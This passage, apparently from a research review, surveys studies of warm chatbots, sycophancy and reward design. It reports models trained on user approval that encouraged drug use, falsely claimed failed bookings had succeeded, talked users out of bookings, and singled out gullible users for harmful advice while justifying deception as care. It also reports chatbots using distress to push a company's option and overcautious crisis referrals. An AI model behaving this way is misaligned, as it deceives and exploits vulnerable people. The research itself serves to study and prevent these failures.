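| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |
| All four, adjusted for model and task | 7.4 |
| All four, user says they are sad | 11.9 |
| All four, user admires or defers to the chatbot | 5.2 |
| All four, user states a false belief | 11.0 |
| All four, user states a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

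The original models got 4% to 35% of the plain questions wrong, depending on the task, so these increases are large in relative terms, averaging 60%. The paper's abstract reports a rise of 10 to 30 percentage points, which is larger than any of the task averages. Increases that large seem to come from particular models in the harder conditions.

In the paper's illustration, a user feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model replies that the Earth is a sphere, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees with the user. Overall, warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief.

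But much of the increase in errors did not come from agreeing with the user. The warm models also made more mistakes on plain trivia questions, where the user had given no opinion to agree with. The gap averaged 6.8 points on plain questions, more than half of the 12.1-point gap when the user added both an emotion and a false belief.

The effect of sadness is easier to link to warmth. Training for warmth added about 74 wrong answers per 1,000 questions when users said nothing about themselves, and about 119 when they said they were sad. Anger and happiness made no clear difference.

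### Whether warmth was the cause

Fine-tuning can degrade a model whatever style it teaches. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and unemotional. These cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original models' to 13 below, and were consistently lower than the warm models'.

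Other tests ruled out a general loss of ability. The warm models did about as well as the originals on school mathematics and on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the gap only from 7.4 points to 7.0. The warm models seem to have kept most of their knowledge but used it less reliably in conversation.

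Prompting models to be warm, without training them, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects. Accuracy fell most when users stated a false belief, by 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b.

The cold models are an imperfect comparison, because being told to be direct may help a model answer correctly. A neutral style would be fairer, and Shi and colleagues tested something close to it. They fine-tuned three small models on 15,870 ShareGPT conversations, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites. Both studies used tests of trivia, common misconceptions and medicine. Average accuracy across those tests and the three models fell by 6.3 points after training on the original replies and by 5.9 after training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to distribution shift, meaning that the training conversations were too unlike the test questions, rather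 than to warmth.

The two studies conflict less than this suggests. Small models may be more fragile, and Ibrahim and colleagues used only larger ones for their cold comparison. Shi and colleagues trained on about ten times as many conversations and used multiple-choice versions of two of the three shared tests, which give a model's tone less chance to affect its answer. The original replies came from an older ChatGPT, and imitating them could make a newer model worse.

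Their sycophancy test could hardly have detected an effect of warmth, because the models gave the sycophantic answer about 95% of the time before any training. In small models, much of the lost accuracy probably comes from fine-tuning itself. But fine-tuning alone doesn't explain why warm models did even worse when users were sad. That further drop remains the best evidence that warmth matters.

### Accommodation and persuasion

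Accommodation means moving toward what the user already thinks or wants, whereas targeted persuasion serves the persuader's goal. One way to tell them apart is to vary the user's belief and keep everything else the same. If one user thinks the capital of France is London and another thinks it is Madrid, an accommodating model will tend to agree with both. A model trying to convince users that the capital is London will try to change the second user's mind.

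By this test, the warm models were accommodating, because Ibrahim and colleagues gave them no conclusion to promote and the false beliefs came from the users. The chatbots with a hidden aim in Sabour and colleagues' experiment were persuading people, because they steered them toward a harmful option the researchers had chosen in advance.

The same difference would appear with the woman who asks about her subscription at one in the morning. An accommodating chatbot would encourage whichever choice she was already leaning toward, while one designed to sell would push her to renew either way.

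Accommodation can still do harm. The sentences about sadness had nothing to do with the questions, so the users' feelings did not justify the changes in content that made more answers wrong.

A company could also profit from accommodation without giving its chatbot a sales target. Suppose people lean toward renewing when they feel lonely at night and toward cancelling at noon. A chatbot that agrees with them at both times favours neither decision, but the company can choose when to send the renewal notice. If the company sends it at night, the chatbot's agreement will bring in renewals.

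Emotional remarks in a prompt can change a model's answers even if the model wasn't trained to be warm. When Shi and colleagues added such remarks to medical questions, the accuracy of an ordinary Llama model fell from 43% to 29%. The model sometimes suggested crisis services instead of answering, which was an error of caution rather than flattery.

### Disagreeable users and calm replies

In most training conversations, a friendly reply also does what the user asks, so a model has little chance to learn to be kind while refusing. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (June 2026), Cheung and Yang tried to provide that chance by using GPT-4o to rewrite ShareGPT conversations with blunter, more sceptical users and warm, calming replies. They then fine-tuned four small models on the rewritten conversations and tested whether the models would comply with harmful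 requests.

They compared this method with ordinary warm training, which followed Ibrahim and colleagues' procedure, and with a version that made the users disagreeable but did not change the replies. The table shows how often each model complied with 300 harmful requests.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary warm training | Disagreeable users, original replies | Disagreeable users, warm and calming replies |
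|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 38.0% | 51.7% | 18.0% | 42.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.7% | 56.3% | 22.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3% | 49.0% | 35.7% | 41.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.7% | 36.0% | 32.3% | 26.7% |

The full method did better than ordinary warm training in all four models, although only the Llama result remains statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On a second set of 265 requests, many of which used tricks to get around refusals, it did better in three models and worse in Qwen. The results are less encouraging when compared with the models before fine-tuning, since compliance with the first set fell a lot in two models and rose slightly in the other two.

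All four models became warmer on the same GPT-2 measure. But Llama and Mistral gained only about half as much warmth as they did from ordinary warm training, and this smaller gain could account for part of their improvement.

Cheung and Yang also trained models on existing collections of conversations. Training on EmpatheticDialogues, a standard collection for teaching empathy, raised Qwen's compliance from 40% to 75%. Training on a collection with disagreeable users reduced compliance in all four models. In a third experiment, which used mental-health conversations they had rewritten, the full method led to less harmful compliance than ordinary warm training in every model on both sets of requests.

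It is unclear how much the disagreeable users contributed, because the researchers did not give the same calming replies to ordinary users for comparison. The instructions for writing the replies also differed. Those for ordinary warm training told GPT-4o to write like the user's closest friend and to validate their feelings. The new ones told it to refuse harmful requests when necessary and to avoid sycophantic agreement. Cheung and Yang emphasize that their method needs no safety labels, but the new instructions put some safety guidance into the data.

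The scoring was also crude, because software counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry". When a user asked how to torture someone, one model apologized, replied that it wasn't sure what the user meant, and offered to help if they could explain. That is better than giving instructions, but it isn't a clear refusal. In another example, the model answered five different questions about a hacking tool with much the same introduction to it. Some of the improvement in safety may therefore have come from models becoming less responsive.

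Cheung and Yang suggest that their training separates warmth from compliance inside the model. They estimated a direction in the model's activations for each and measured the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In Llama, the cosine was 0.85 before fine-tuning, 0.029 after ordinary warm training and 0.026 after the new method. The new method also gave a slightly lower value than ordinary warm training in Mistral and SmolLM3, but a higher one in Qwen. The differences between the two methods are tiny, and ordinary warm training also moved the directions apart, although the theory predicts that it should bring them closer together. Cheung and Yang rightly call this evidence exploratory.

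The experiments did not test whether the models became more persuasive or agreed with users' false beliefs. A model that refuses requests about torture might still agree with a sad user who says the Earth is flat.

### Other ways to keep warmth and honesty together

Shi and colleagues came closer to testing for the problem that Ibrahim and colleagues found. They built a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled their tests and wrote a warm answer to each. On the same three factual tests as before, average accuracy fell by about half a point, and most of their measures of empathy improved. Adding emotional remarks to trivia questions lowered the warm models' accuracy about as much as it lowered the original models' accuracy, or less. So training a small model to be warm need not make it much less accurate, at least when the training data resemble the tests.

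Honesty under pressure was more of a problem. Scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points in the three warm models on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs when pressed. A second version of the training taught models to be firm with users who wanted agreement and warm with users who wanted emotional support. All three models trained this way were more honest than their uniformly warm counterparts, but usually less empathetic. The result needs repeating because the honesty test has only 125 items and warmth did not lower honesty relative to neutral training in the earlier ShareGPT experiment.

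Warm replies can also offer comfort in place of help. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) gives the example of someone who has lost their job, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. A bad reply tells them to take time to process the news and never mentions unemployment benefits. To find such replies, raters imagined deleting every purely comforting sentence and judged whether a useful answer remained.

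Ariel and Laban traced this failure through the training of OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage. When questions combined distress with a practical obstacle, 52.3% of replies offered comfort in place of help, both before and after supervised fine-tuning. The rate fell to 13.8% after preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. Comfort therefore doesn't have to replace useful advice. But a model can give useful advice and still flatter the user. In a separate check of 80 replies, 28 were sycophantic and 6 lacked substance, but only 3 had both problems.

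A carefully written prompt may achieve a good deal with current models. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026) tested eight leading models in ten-turn conversations with a simulated user who pressed for agreement or shared difficult feelings. With an ordinary prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the scenarios designed to test for sycophancy. Seven of the eight rarely failed to acknowledge feelings properly.

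Pulipaka and colleagues found that prompting Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first reduced its sycophancy from 64.4% to 7.4%, but it failed to respond properly to feelings more often, up from 5.5% to 41.8%. With a second prompt, to be both honest and proportionately warm, sycophancy fell to 24.9% and the model responded to feelings at least as well as before. Three other models showed the same pattern. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote the second prompt to do well on their own scoring rules, so it might help less elsewhere. They also found that 94% of the sycophancy failures came after the first reply, which suggests that single-question tests, like those of Ibrahim and colleagues, miss much of the problem.

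Anthropic reports reducing sycophancy in a commercial model by changing its training data. When people asked Claude for personal guidance, it was sycophantic in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic then added synthetic examples of relationship guidance to the training data for Claude Opus 4.7. That model's sycophancy rate on relationships was half that of Opus 4.6, and it improved in other areas too. The two versions presumably differed in other ways, so the new data may not explain the whole improvement. The figures also don't show whether Opus 4.7 was as warm as Opus 4.6.

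### Inherent or learned

A model can be kind to someone without agreeing with them. It can say that it is sorry they have had an awful week and also that the Earth is round. Any inherent link between warmth and agreement would have to come from how language models represent warmth, and the evidence suggests that such a link exists but is weak.

*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) steered an older model, Llama 2, away from sycophancy. Its sycophancy score fell from 85 to 46 out of 100, but its warmth score also fell, from 61.5 to 26.5. When the researchers mathematically separated the sycophancy and warmth directions and steered toward warmth as well, sycophancy was 51.5 and warmth recovered to about 43. Part of what they measured as warmth therefore seems to be agreement. Steering toward warmth alone did not increase sycophancy,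 though at 85 it had little room to rise.

Other work suggests that developers can reduce sycophantic agreement separately from other behavior. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that praising users and agreeing with their mistakes lie along different internal directions, and that changing one need not change the other. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that a few components early in the network carry the user's stated opinion. Disabling them greatly reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact. Neither finding shows how such changes would affect warmth.

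The link between agreeableness and sycophancy also varies between models, which suggests that it is avoidable. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had models play characters who were more or less agreeable. More agreeable characters were more sycophantic in 9 of 13 models, but less sycophantic in GPT-OSS 20B.

The training data therefore look like the main cause. As Ibrahim and colleagues point out, people often soften the truth to be kind, and models learn from what people write. But removing such examples may not be enough. Pulipaka and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which models trained on carefully filtered data were still sycophantic. Models probably also need examples of warm disagreement. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using replies from skilled therapists.

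No study covered here has shown that a model trained this way can pass the original test. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a large model on warm disagreement, another on ordinary warm replies and a third on neutral rewrites, then ask all three the same questions with and without statements of sadness and false beliefs. If the first copy was as warm as the second and as accurate as the third, even with sad users, developers would know they could train a model to be warm without making it accommodate false beliefs.

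## Rewarding users' reactions, and objectives that remove the incentive to steer

Besides giving a model warm examples to copy, developers can reward it for users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up or a better mood. Training then favours whatever produces those reactions. In simulations, models trained on approval encouraged drug use, hid their failures and targeted the most susceptible users with some of their worst behaviour. Researchers have proposed objectives that do not reward a model for changing a user's mind. But comforting people also changes how they feel, so someone has to decide which changes to reward.

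### Thumbs-up from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of the problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and had it talk to users simulated by a language model. The reward was the simulated users' approval or disapproval of its replies. After each round of training, the updated model talked to more users, and training continued until approval stopped rising.

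The conversations were of four kinds:

- In therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved of encouragement.
- In booking conversations, the model tried to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the model's later replies more highly.
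- In political conversations, users approved of agreement.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use and violence, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the drawbacks of smoking, and agreed with extreme political views.

In the therapy and political conversations, the model accommodated users by going along with what they already wanted. The advice conversations are closer to targeted persuasion. Those users were undecided, and the model moved them toward whichever choice would raise its ratings, although nobody had given it the goal of getting people to smoke.

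### How the models singled out susceptible users

Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging a relapse. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. Most approved of sound advice, but a minority approved of encouragement to relapse. Each conversation began with background about the user, and the minority's background suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot.

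The model learned to encourage the minority's harmful plans while advising everyone else properly, even when the minority was only 2% of users. It could distinguish these users by other differences in the background, even without a statement that they were gullible.

A hypothetical example shows why training would find this strategy. Suppose that most users approve of sound advice 80% of the time and of harmful encouragement 10% of the time, while a susceptible 2% approve of sound advice 20% of the time and of harmful encouragement 90% of the time. A model that gives everyone sound advice earns approval in 78.8% of conversations, and one that gives everyone harmful encouragement earns it in 11.6%. A model that can tell the two groups apart, and encourages only the susceptible users, earns it in 80.2%. The gain is small, but training on approval would still reward it, and a developer who looked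 only at average approval would see a slight improvement.

This experiment shows a more direct link between the user model and leverage over users than the tests of political chatbots did. The information about the user was useful mainly for deciding whom to treat badly and probably did little to make any argument more convincing.

Williams and colleagues also asked the trained model to reason in writing before it replied. Its reasoning nearly always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing, and often expressed willingness to deceive users for their own supposed good. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but a developer who searched this model's reasoning for openly selfish motives would have found few.

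### Fixes that failed

Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. However, it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

The safety examples may have been part of the problem. Some came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human preferences between pairs of replies. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), an earlier analysis of that collection found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred.

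The other fix used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. Williams and colleagues tried several versions, including one that gave GPT-4o-mini written principles, and none was clearly best. Filtering often helped, but in the therapy and political conversations, the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline cases that the filter let through.

In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. For example, it might ask whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. This question is harder to catch than a lie because it contains no false statement and could come from a considerate travel agent.

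Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the tests showed no change, presumably because their questions did not resemble messages from the users the model had learned to exploit.

The main limitation is that Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward bad advice. The experiment shows what training does if such users exist, but not how common they are. It also used small models, although the same behaviours appeared in larger ones with up to 27 billion parameters.

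Paid raters offer some protection, because a model usually has no information about the person rating it and can't tailor its tactics to them. But raters can still reward agreement in general. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites a 2025 study in which Hong and colleagues compared 17 models and found that alignment tuning, the training meant to make models behave as people want, increased sycophancy. Larger models and those trained to reason were less sycophantic.

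### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months after that experiment appeared, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, adding a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic, but it had passed a review that, by OpenAI's account, was fairly thorough.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", but they were mostly concerned about its tone and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although it was researching mirroring of users and emotional reliance. It trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts and later called this "the wrong call".

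The trial could hardly have revealed the problem, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. A model that has learned to please people will look better in a trial that measures whether people are pleased.

The clicks were only one of several changes in the update, which also altered how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI said in its first statement, which Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It is unclear from the account whether the model treated susceptible users differently. Its sycophancy was widespread enough that people noticed within days, but behaviour aimed at 2% of users might have lasted much longer.

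*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of chatbots already in public use, gives more detail on the problems with thumbs-up clicks. Users often clicked at the end of a conversation, while exchanging pleasantries with the chatbot, so a model trained to predict clicks learned to favour flattery. They also tended not to click on clarifying questions and to reward the final answer instead. A model trained on these clicks may also score the user's existing mood rather than the latest reply.

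The developers decided these predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward, but still used them as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies. Using them this way probably reduces the pressure toward flattery without removing it.

### Rewarding a better mood

Rewarding a model for improving someone's mood sounds kinder than rewarding it for winning their approval. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, tried rewarding improvements in mood. They used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to simulate users, each with a personality, a situation, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention.

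After every reply, the simulated user reasoned about how it made them feel, updated an emotion score from 0 to 100, and wrote the next message. Each conversation lasted at most ten turns. The reward was the final emotion score divided by 100.

Training raised a small model's score on a test of emotional support from 13.3 to 79.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the leading models at the time, scored 82.4. The share of conversations in which the small model, Qwen2.5-7B, failed badly fell from 76% to 9%. It lost about one point on a mathematics test and two on a test of following instructions, and did slightly better at coding.

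Some of that improvement may come from learning to please DeepSeek-V3, which by default simulated the users in both training and testing. With more reserved simulated users, who accepted fewer of its suggestions, the trained model scored 59.6. That is still far above its starting score on the original test, so it had probably learned something more general.

Wang and colleagues call the emotion scores verifiable because each follows from explicit reasoning about the user's personality, goals and conversation so far. That reasoning makes the scores easier to inspect, but there is no correct answer to compare them with. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls empathetic conversation "inherently non-verifiable" for this reason.

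The reward could also encourage dependence. The model's instructions told it to improve its friend's mood or "make your relationship with them closer", and the simulation left out longer-term effects on the user, such as those a month later. During training, praise and what the researchers call deep empathy became much more common, while advice stayed rare. Deep empathy, as they define it, includes self-disclosure that agrees with the user and stories about the supporter's own life, which a chatbot would have to make up.

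The researchers argue that their model resisted reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the designers wanted. Their evidence is that it did not raise its scores simply by writing longer replies. However, it could still have raised them through flattery or excessive agreement.

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) later tested the RLVER models for a form of sycophancy, measuring how often they sided with people who described a situation in which they had been at fault. One RLVER model's endorsement score was 0.03 higher than the original model's according to one AI judge, and 0.06 higher according to another. Scores for other RLVER models also rose. The score for Kardia-R1, a different model trained for empathy, rose from 0.30 to 0.64.

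These comparisons can't show that the emotion reward was responsible, because each trained model differed from its original in data, reward and training method. One of the two models the researchers named in advance as their main tests also showed no clear effect.

Standard tests largely missed the change. One popular measure of validation counted most warm replies as validating, even when they told the person they were at fault. Because it measured warmth rather than endorsement, it could stay the same when endorsement increased. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* did not test whether the models would steer users toward a goal, and no published study seems to have tested RLVER models for manipulation.

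Later methods keep the basic idea. *MICA* (2026) rewards each reply for bringing a simulated user closer to having their emotional needs met, so a good reply gets credit even if the conversation began badly. *Echo-N1* (2025) adds a second reward for a "captivating, human-like" style. This style might make a chatbot more pleasant to talk to, but it resembles the relationship-seeking that made people sadder when their conversations ended.

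### Three ways to score two replies

A hypothetical example shows how the choice of reward matters. A user tells a chatbot late at night that she feels alone. One reply comforts her and suggests that she ring a friend in the morning. The other comforts her just as well, but tells her that the chatbot understands her better than her friends do and invites her back the next night.

She rates each reply out of 10. The first gets 3 points for its useful suggestion and 4 for comforting her. The second gets 1 point for its suggestion, 4 for comforting her, and 3 for the pleasure of feeling uniquely understood. After a month of replies like the second, she has seen less of her friends and regrets it.

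| Score (invented numbers) | Comforts | Comforts and fosters dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 7 | 8 |
| Rating a month later | 7 | 4 |
| No credit for effects through her mood | 3 | 1 |

Training on her immediate rating would favour the reply that fosters dependence. Her later rating reverses the order only because she came to regret what happened. If she had come to prefer the chatbot to her friends, she might have given that reply a 9.

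The last score is the rating she would have given each reply if it had left her feeling as a neutral reply would have. Only the points for useful suggestions remain, so the score doesn't depend on how she changes.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt developed the general idea behind the last score in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify how it should be and easy to manipulate with bad results. A person's political beliefs are one of their examples, and a lonely user's mood could also qualify.

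Their method uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In the chatbot's case, one arrow runs from the reply to the user's practical situation, such as whether she has a plan to see someone, and another runs from the reply to her mood. Her situation and mood each have an arrow to the reward, and they also affect each other over time. The chatbot has an incentive to control her mood if a path of arrows runs from its reply, through her mood, to the reward.

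To remove that incentive, the designers cut the arrows that lead from the reply to her later moods, including those that pass through her situation. They then calculate the reward as if her mood had developed as it would have after some default reply:

score(*a*) = *U*(*a*, *Z*<sub>*ā*</sub>)

Here *a* is the reply, *ā* is the default reply, *Z*<sub>*ā*</sub> is the mood that would have followed the default, and *U* is the reward. The arrows out of her mood remain, so the chatbot can still detect her sadness and take it into account. In principle, it can do this without an incentive to change her mood.

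Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but someone is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long path, because it calculates its reward as if the person were still blocking the short one.

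But if the person has already fallen in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. This could be a serious gap for a chatbot. The woman who asks about her subscription at one in the morning was lonely before the chatbot replied. An objective that gives no credit for making her lonelier might still reward the chatbot for using her existing loneliness to sell her a renewal. To prevent this, the designers would also have to treat her decision to renew as delicate.

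Removing an incentive also doesn't prevent side effects. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method, path-specific objectives, on a simulated recommendation system whose users became more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing recommendation accuracy, but it didn't stop the drift, some of which occurred even when recommendations were random. Similarly, a chatbot with no incentive to foster dependence might still foster some by being pleasant company at any hour.

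Nobody can observe how a real user would have felt after a different reply. Over several turns, even a randomized experiment cannot identify the necessary effects without further assumptions. With a simulator like RLVER's, researchers could replay the same conversation with another reply and compare the results, but the comparison would be only as accurate as the simulator's imitation of human feelings.

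### Penalizing changes in preferences

Designers can also allow a system to influence people but penalize it for doing so. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, using simulated users for whom some possible tastes were easier to satisfy than others. A system trained to maximize long-term engagement pushed the users' tastes toward one group of easily satisfied tastes.

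The penalized system had to score well on the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if they had seen random recommendations. Steering a user toward new preferences might raise the first score but would usually lower the other two.

Engagement fell about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. The recommendations' score under users' original preferences rose from −0.08 to 6.21. A company would notice the loss of engagement immediately but would see the benefit only if it had decided to measure it.

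The researchers also trained a model to predict users' preferences from their past choices, since a real company could not observe them directly. The model overrated the unpenalized system but still ranked it below the penalized one. The method has not had a comparable test with real users, whose preferences are more complicated.

A baseline for emotional support is hard to choose. If a lonely person would probably stay lonely without the chatbot, penalizing the chatbot for changing that would discourage it from helping.

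### Which changes should count

The invented example has the same difficulty. Suppose a third reply suggests ringing a friend but offers no sympathy. If the reward gives no credit for effects through mood, this reply earns 3 points, the same as the comforting one. The objective removes the incentive to be kind along with the incentive to foster dependence.

The designers could instead give credit for comfort but not for dependence. The comforting reply would then earn 7 points, the reply that fosters dependence 5, and the reply without sympathy 3. That order seems right, but it depends on a judgement that feeling comforted is good and feeling uniquely understood by a chatbot is not. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what is delicate is a complicated ethical choice.

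In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) suggest that no objective avoids this choice. They compare eight ways of judging an AI system that can change the preferences people use to judge it, and find faults with all eight.

In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want a system to show him conspiracy theories, but he would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points for showing him the first one, which converts him, and earns 100 points for each one after that. It breaks even after two steps and comes out ahead after three, so a system that maximizes Bob's total satisfaction, scored by what he wants at each moment, will convert him if it plans far enough ahead.

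Judging everything by a person's original preferences has the opposite problem. A therapy chatbot that did this might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the user endorsed at first but would later have questioned. Planning only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem either, because some harmful influence, such as clickbait, is rewarded immediately.

Carroll and colleagues recognize that influencing the user may be the main purpose of a therapy chatbot. One of their proposals allows a system to influence a person only if they would prefer this to the system doing nothing, under every set of preferences they might have. Ordinary comfort might pass this test, since few people would regret it in any mood. Fostering dependence would fail if the person would have objected before becoming dependent. But when a person's possible preferences conflict strongly enough, the only policy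 the proposal allows is to do nothing.

### Delayed ratings

Asking users to rate a reply later is easier than modelling what their mood would otherwise have been. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this with shopping advice. They trained one chatbot on ratings that simulated customers gave immediately after a conversation, and another on ratings the customers gave after making a decision and learning how it turned out.

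The researchers then asked 200 people to each shop with one of the two chatbots. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirements. Buyers could then keep or return the product.

| Outcome | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
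| Benefit to the shopper (at most 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots almost equally at first, and a difference appeared only when they found out what they had bought. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, while the other truthfully said that none did.

The later ratings used in training came from simulated outcomes, so nobody actually experienced a bad purchase. The outcomes also did not depend on what the chatbot had claimed, so it had no incentive to raise false hopes. But the training barely changed sycophancy on a separate test, where the relevant score was 68.5% before training, 70.0% after training on immediate ratings and 66.7% after training on later ones.

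Emotional support is harder to judge in hindsight. A buyer can check whether a television has 8K resolution regardless of what the chatbot said, but a month of conversations may change how a person judges those conversations. Carroll and colleagues warn that judging everything by someone's final preferences lets a system influence them without restriction. In the UK trial, the appeal of friendly chatbots faded over four weeks but people's sadness at parting from them did not, so a later rating might correct for novelty but not for attachment.

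The people who answer a survey after a month may also be mostly those still using the app. A developer would need to include people who had left, and to ask everyone about their sleep or friendships as well as their opinion of the chatbot. It could also ask users at the start what kind of help they want, then show them their answer when they give the later rating. That would make it easier to notice if their standards had changed.

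### Written rules

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update. OpenAI's expert testers knew the document well, and the company considered adherence to it when choosing rewards. OpenAI later concluded that stating its goals "isn't enough on its own" without strong tests, and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release.

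The experiment by Williams and colleagues suggests why rules can fail even when a developer uses them in training. Their filter with written principles depended on GPT-4o-mini to detect violations, and a well-timed question about the weather is much harder to recognize as a violation than a lie about a booking.

Rules about a model's purposes may be the hardest to enforce. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot uses the appearance of understanding to deceive or misdirect people. In their study, 20 people texted a chatbot for a month, and 13 came away convinced that AI can understand human values. A rule against weaponized empathy is easy to write, but a model could justify breaking it, since the models that encouraged drug use also explained that they were acting for the user's good.

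A rule about observable conduct is easier to check, such as one that forbids a chatbot from mentioning a user's loneliness as a reason to buy something from the chatbot's owner. Such a rule would miss subtler tactics and would sometimes forbid an honest recommendation. Anthropic's rule that Claude may accept reliance a person would endorse on reflection is more flexible, but someone still has to find out what the person would endorse. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separately measures how often models use manipulative tactics and whether those tactics work.

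### Separating support from suggestion

A developer could reward the comfort and the advice in a reply separately. *Position* (2026) argues that when people reward affirmation, models learn to confuse emotional support with endorsement. It describes conversations in which users were frightened or unsure about what they were experiencing, and the chatbot kept affirming their interpretation instead of offering ordinary explanations.

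The user's reaction could determine the reward for how supportive a reply feels, while a separate judge scored the reply's facts and recommendations without seeing that reaction. If the developer required a minimum score from the judge instead of adding the two scores together, a model couldn't make up for a bad recommendation with a pleasant tone. The judge would still need information about the user's mood when it was relevant, since suggesting a call to a friend is good advice for someone who is lonely.

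*AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes a cruder separation by penalizing replies whose emotional tone is too similar to the user's. With the suggested settings, a similarity of 0.8 would bring a penalty of 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.3), or 0.05 points. This might discourage a model from answering anger with anger. But the penalty would also apply to an appropriately sad reply about a death, and it would miss a cheerful sales pitch to a lonely user.

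Support and suggestion are also hard to separate because the same words can do both. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), a study of everyday conversations with language models, counts encouragement and affirmation as persuasion techniques, so much ordinary comfort is persuasion under its definition. Models used both techniques more often when users were venting their feelings, although the overall amount of persuasion stayed about the same.

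A person's needs can also change during a conversation. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* describes a user who first needs reassurance, then understanding, then practical guidance, and argues that the reward should change accordingly. A chatbot trained this way would often give advice just after making someone feel understood, which may be the kindest time to offer it but also when it needs the most checking.

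## Audits that could tell the two apart

An auditor can look for emotional targeting by asking a chatbot the same question twice and changing only what the user says about her mood. An attuned chatbot will change its tone, and sometimes its advice if her mood is a good reason to. A chatbot that targets her mood will also push her harder toward whatever its owner wants when she is sad than when she is calm. In one such test of 15 language models, 12 used customers' distress or money worries to promote an option the company behind the chatbot had chosen. But these tests can't show whether anyone follows the advice. That takes experiments with people, and even those may not provide the evidence of serious harm that European law requires.

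### The paired audit step by step

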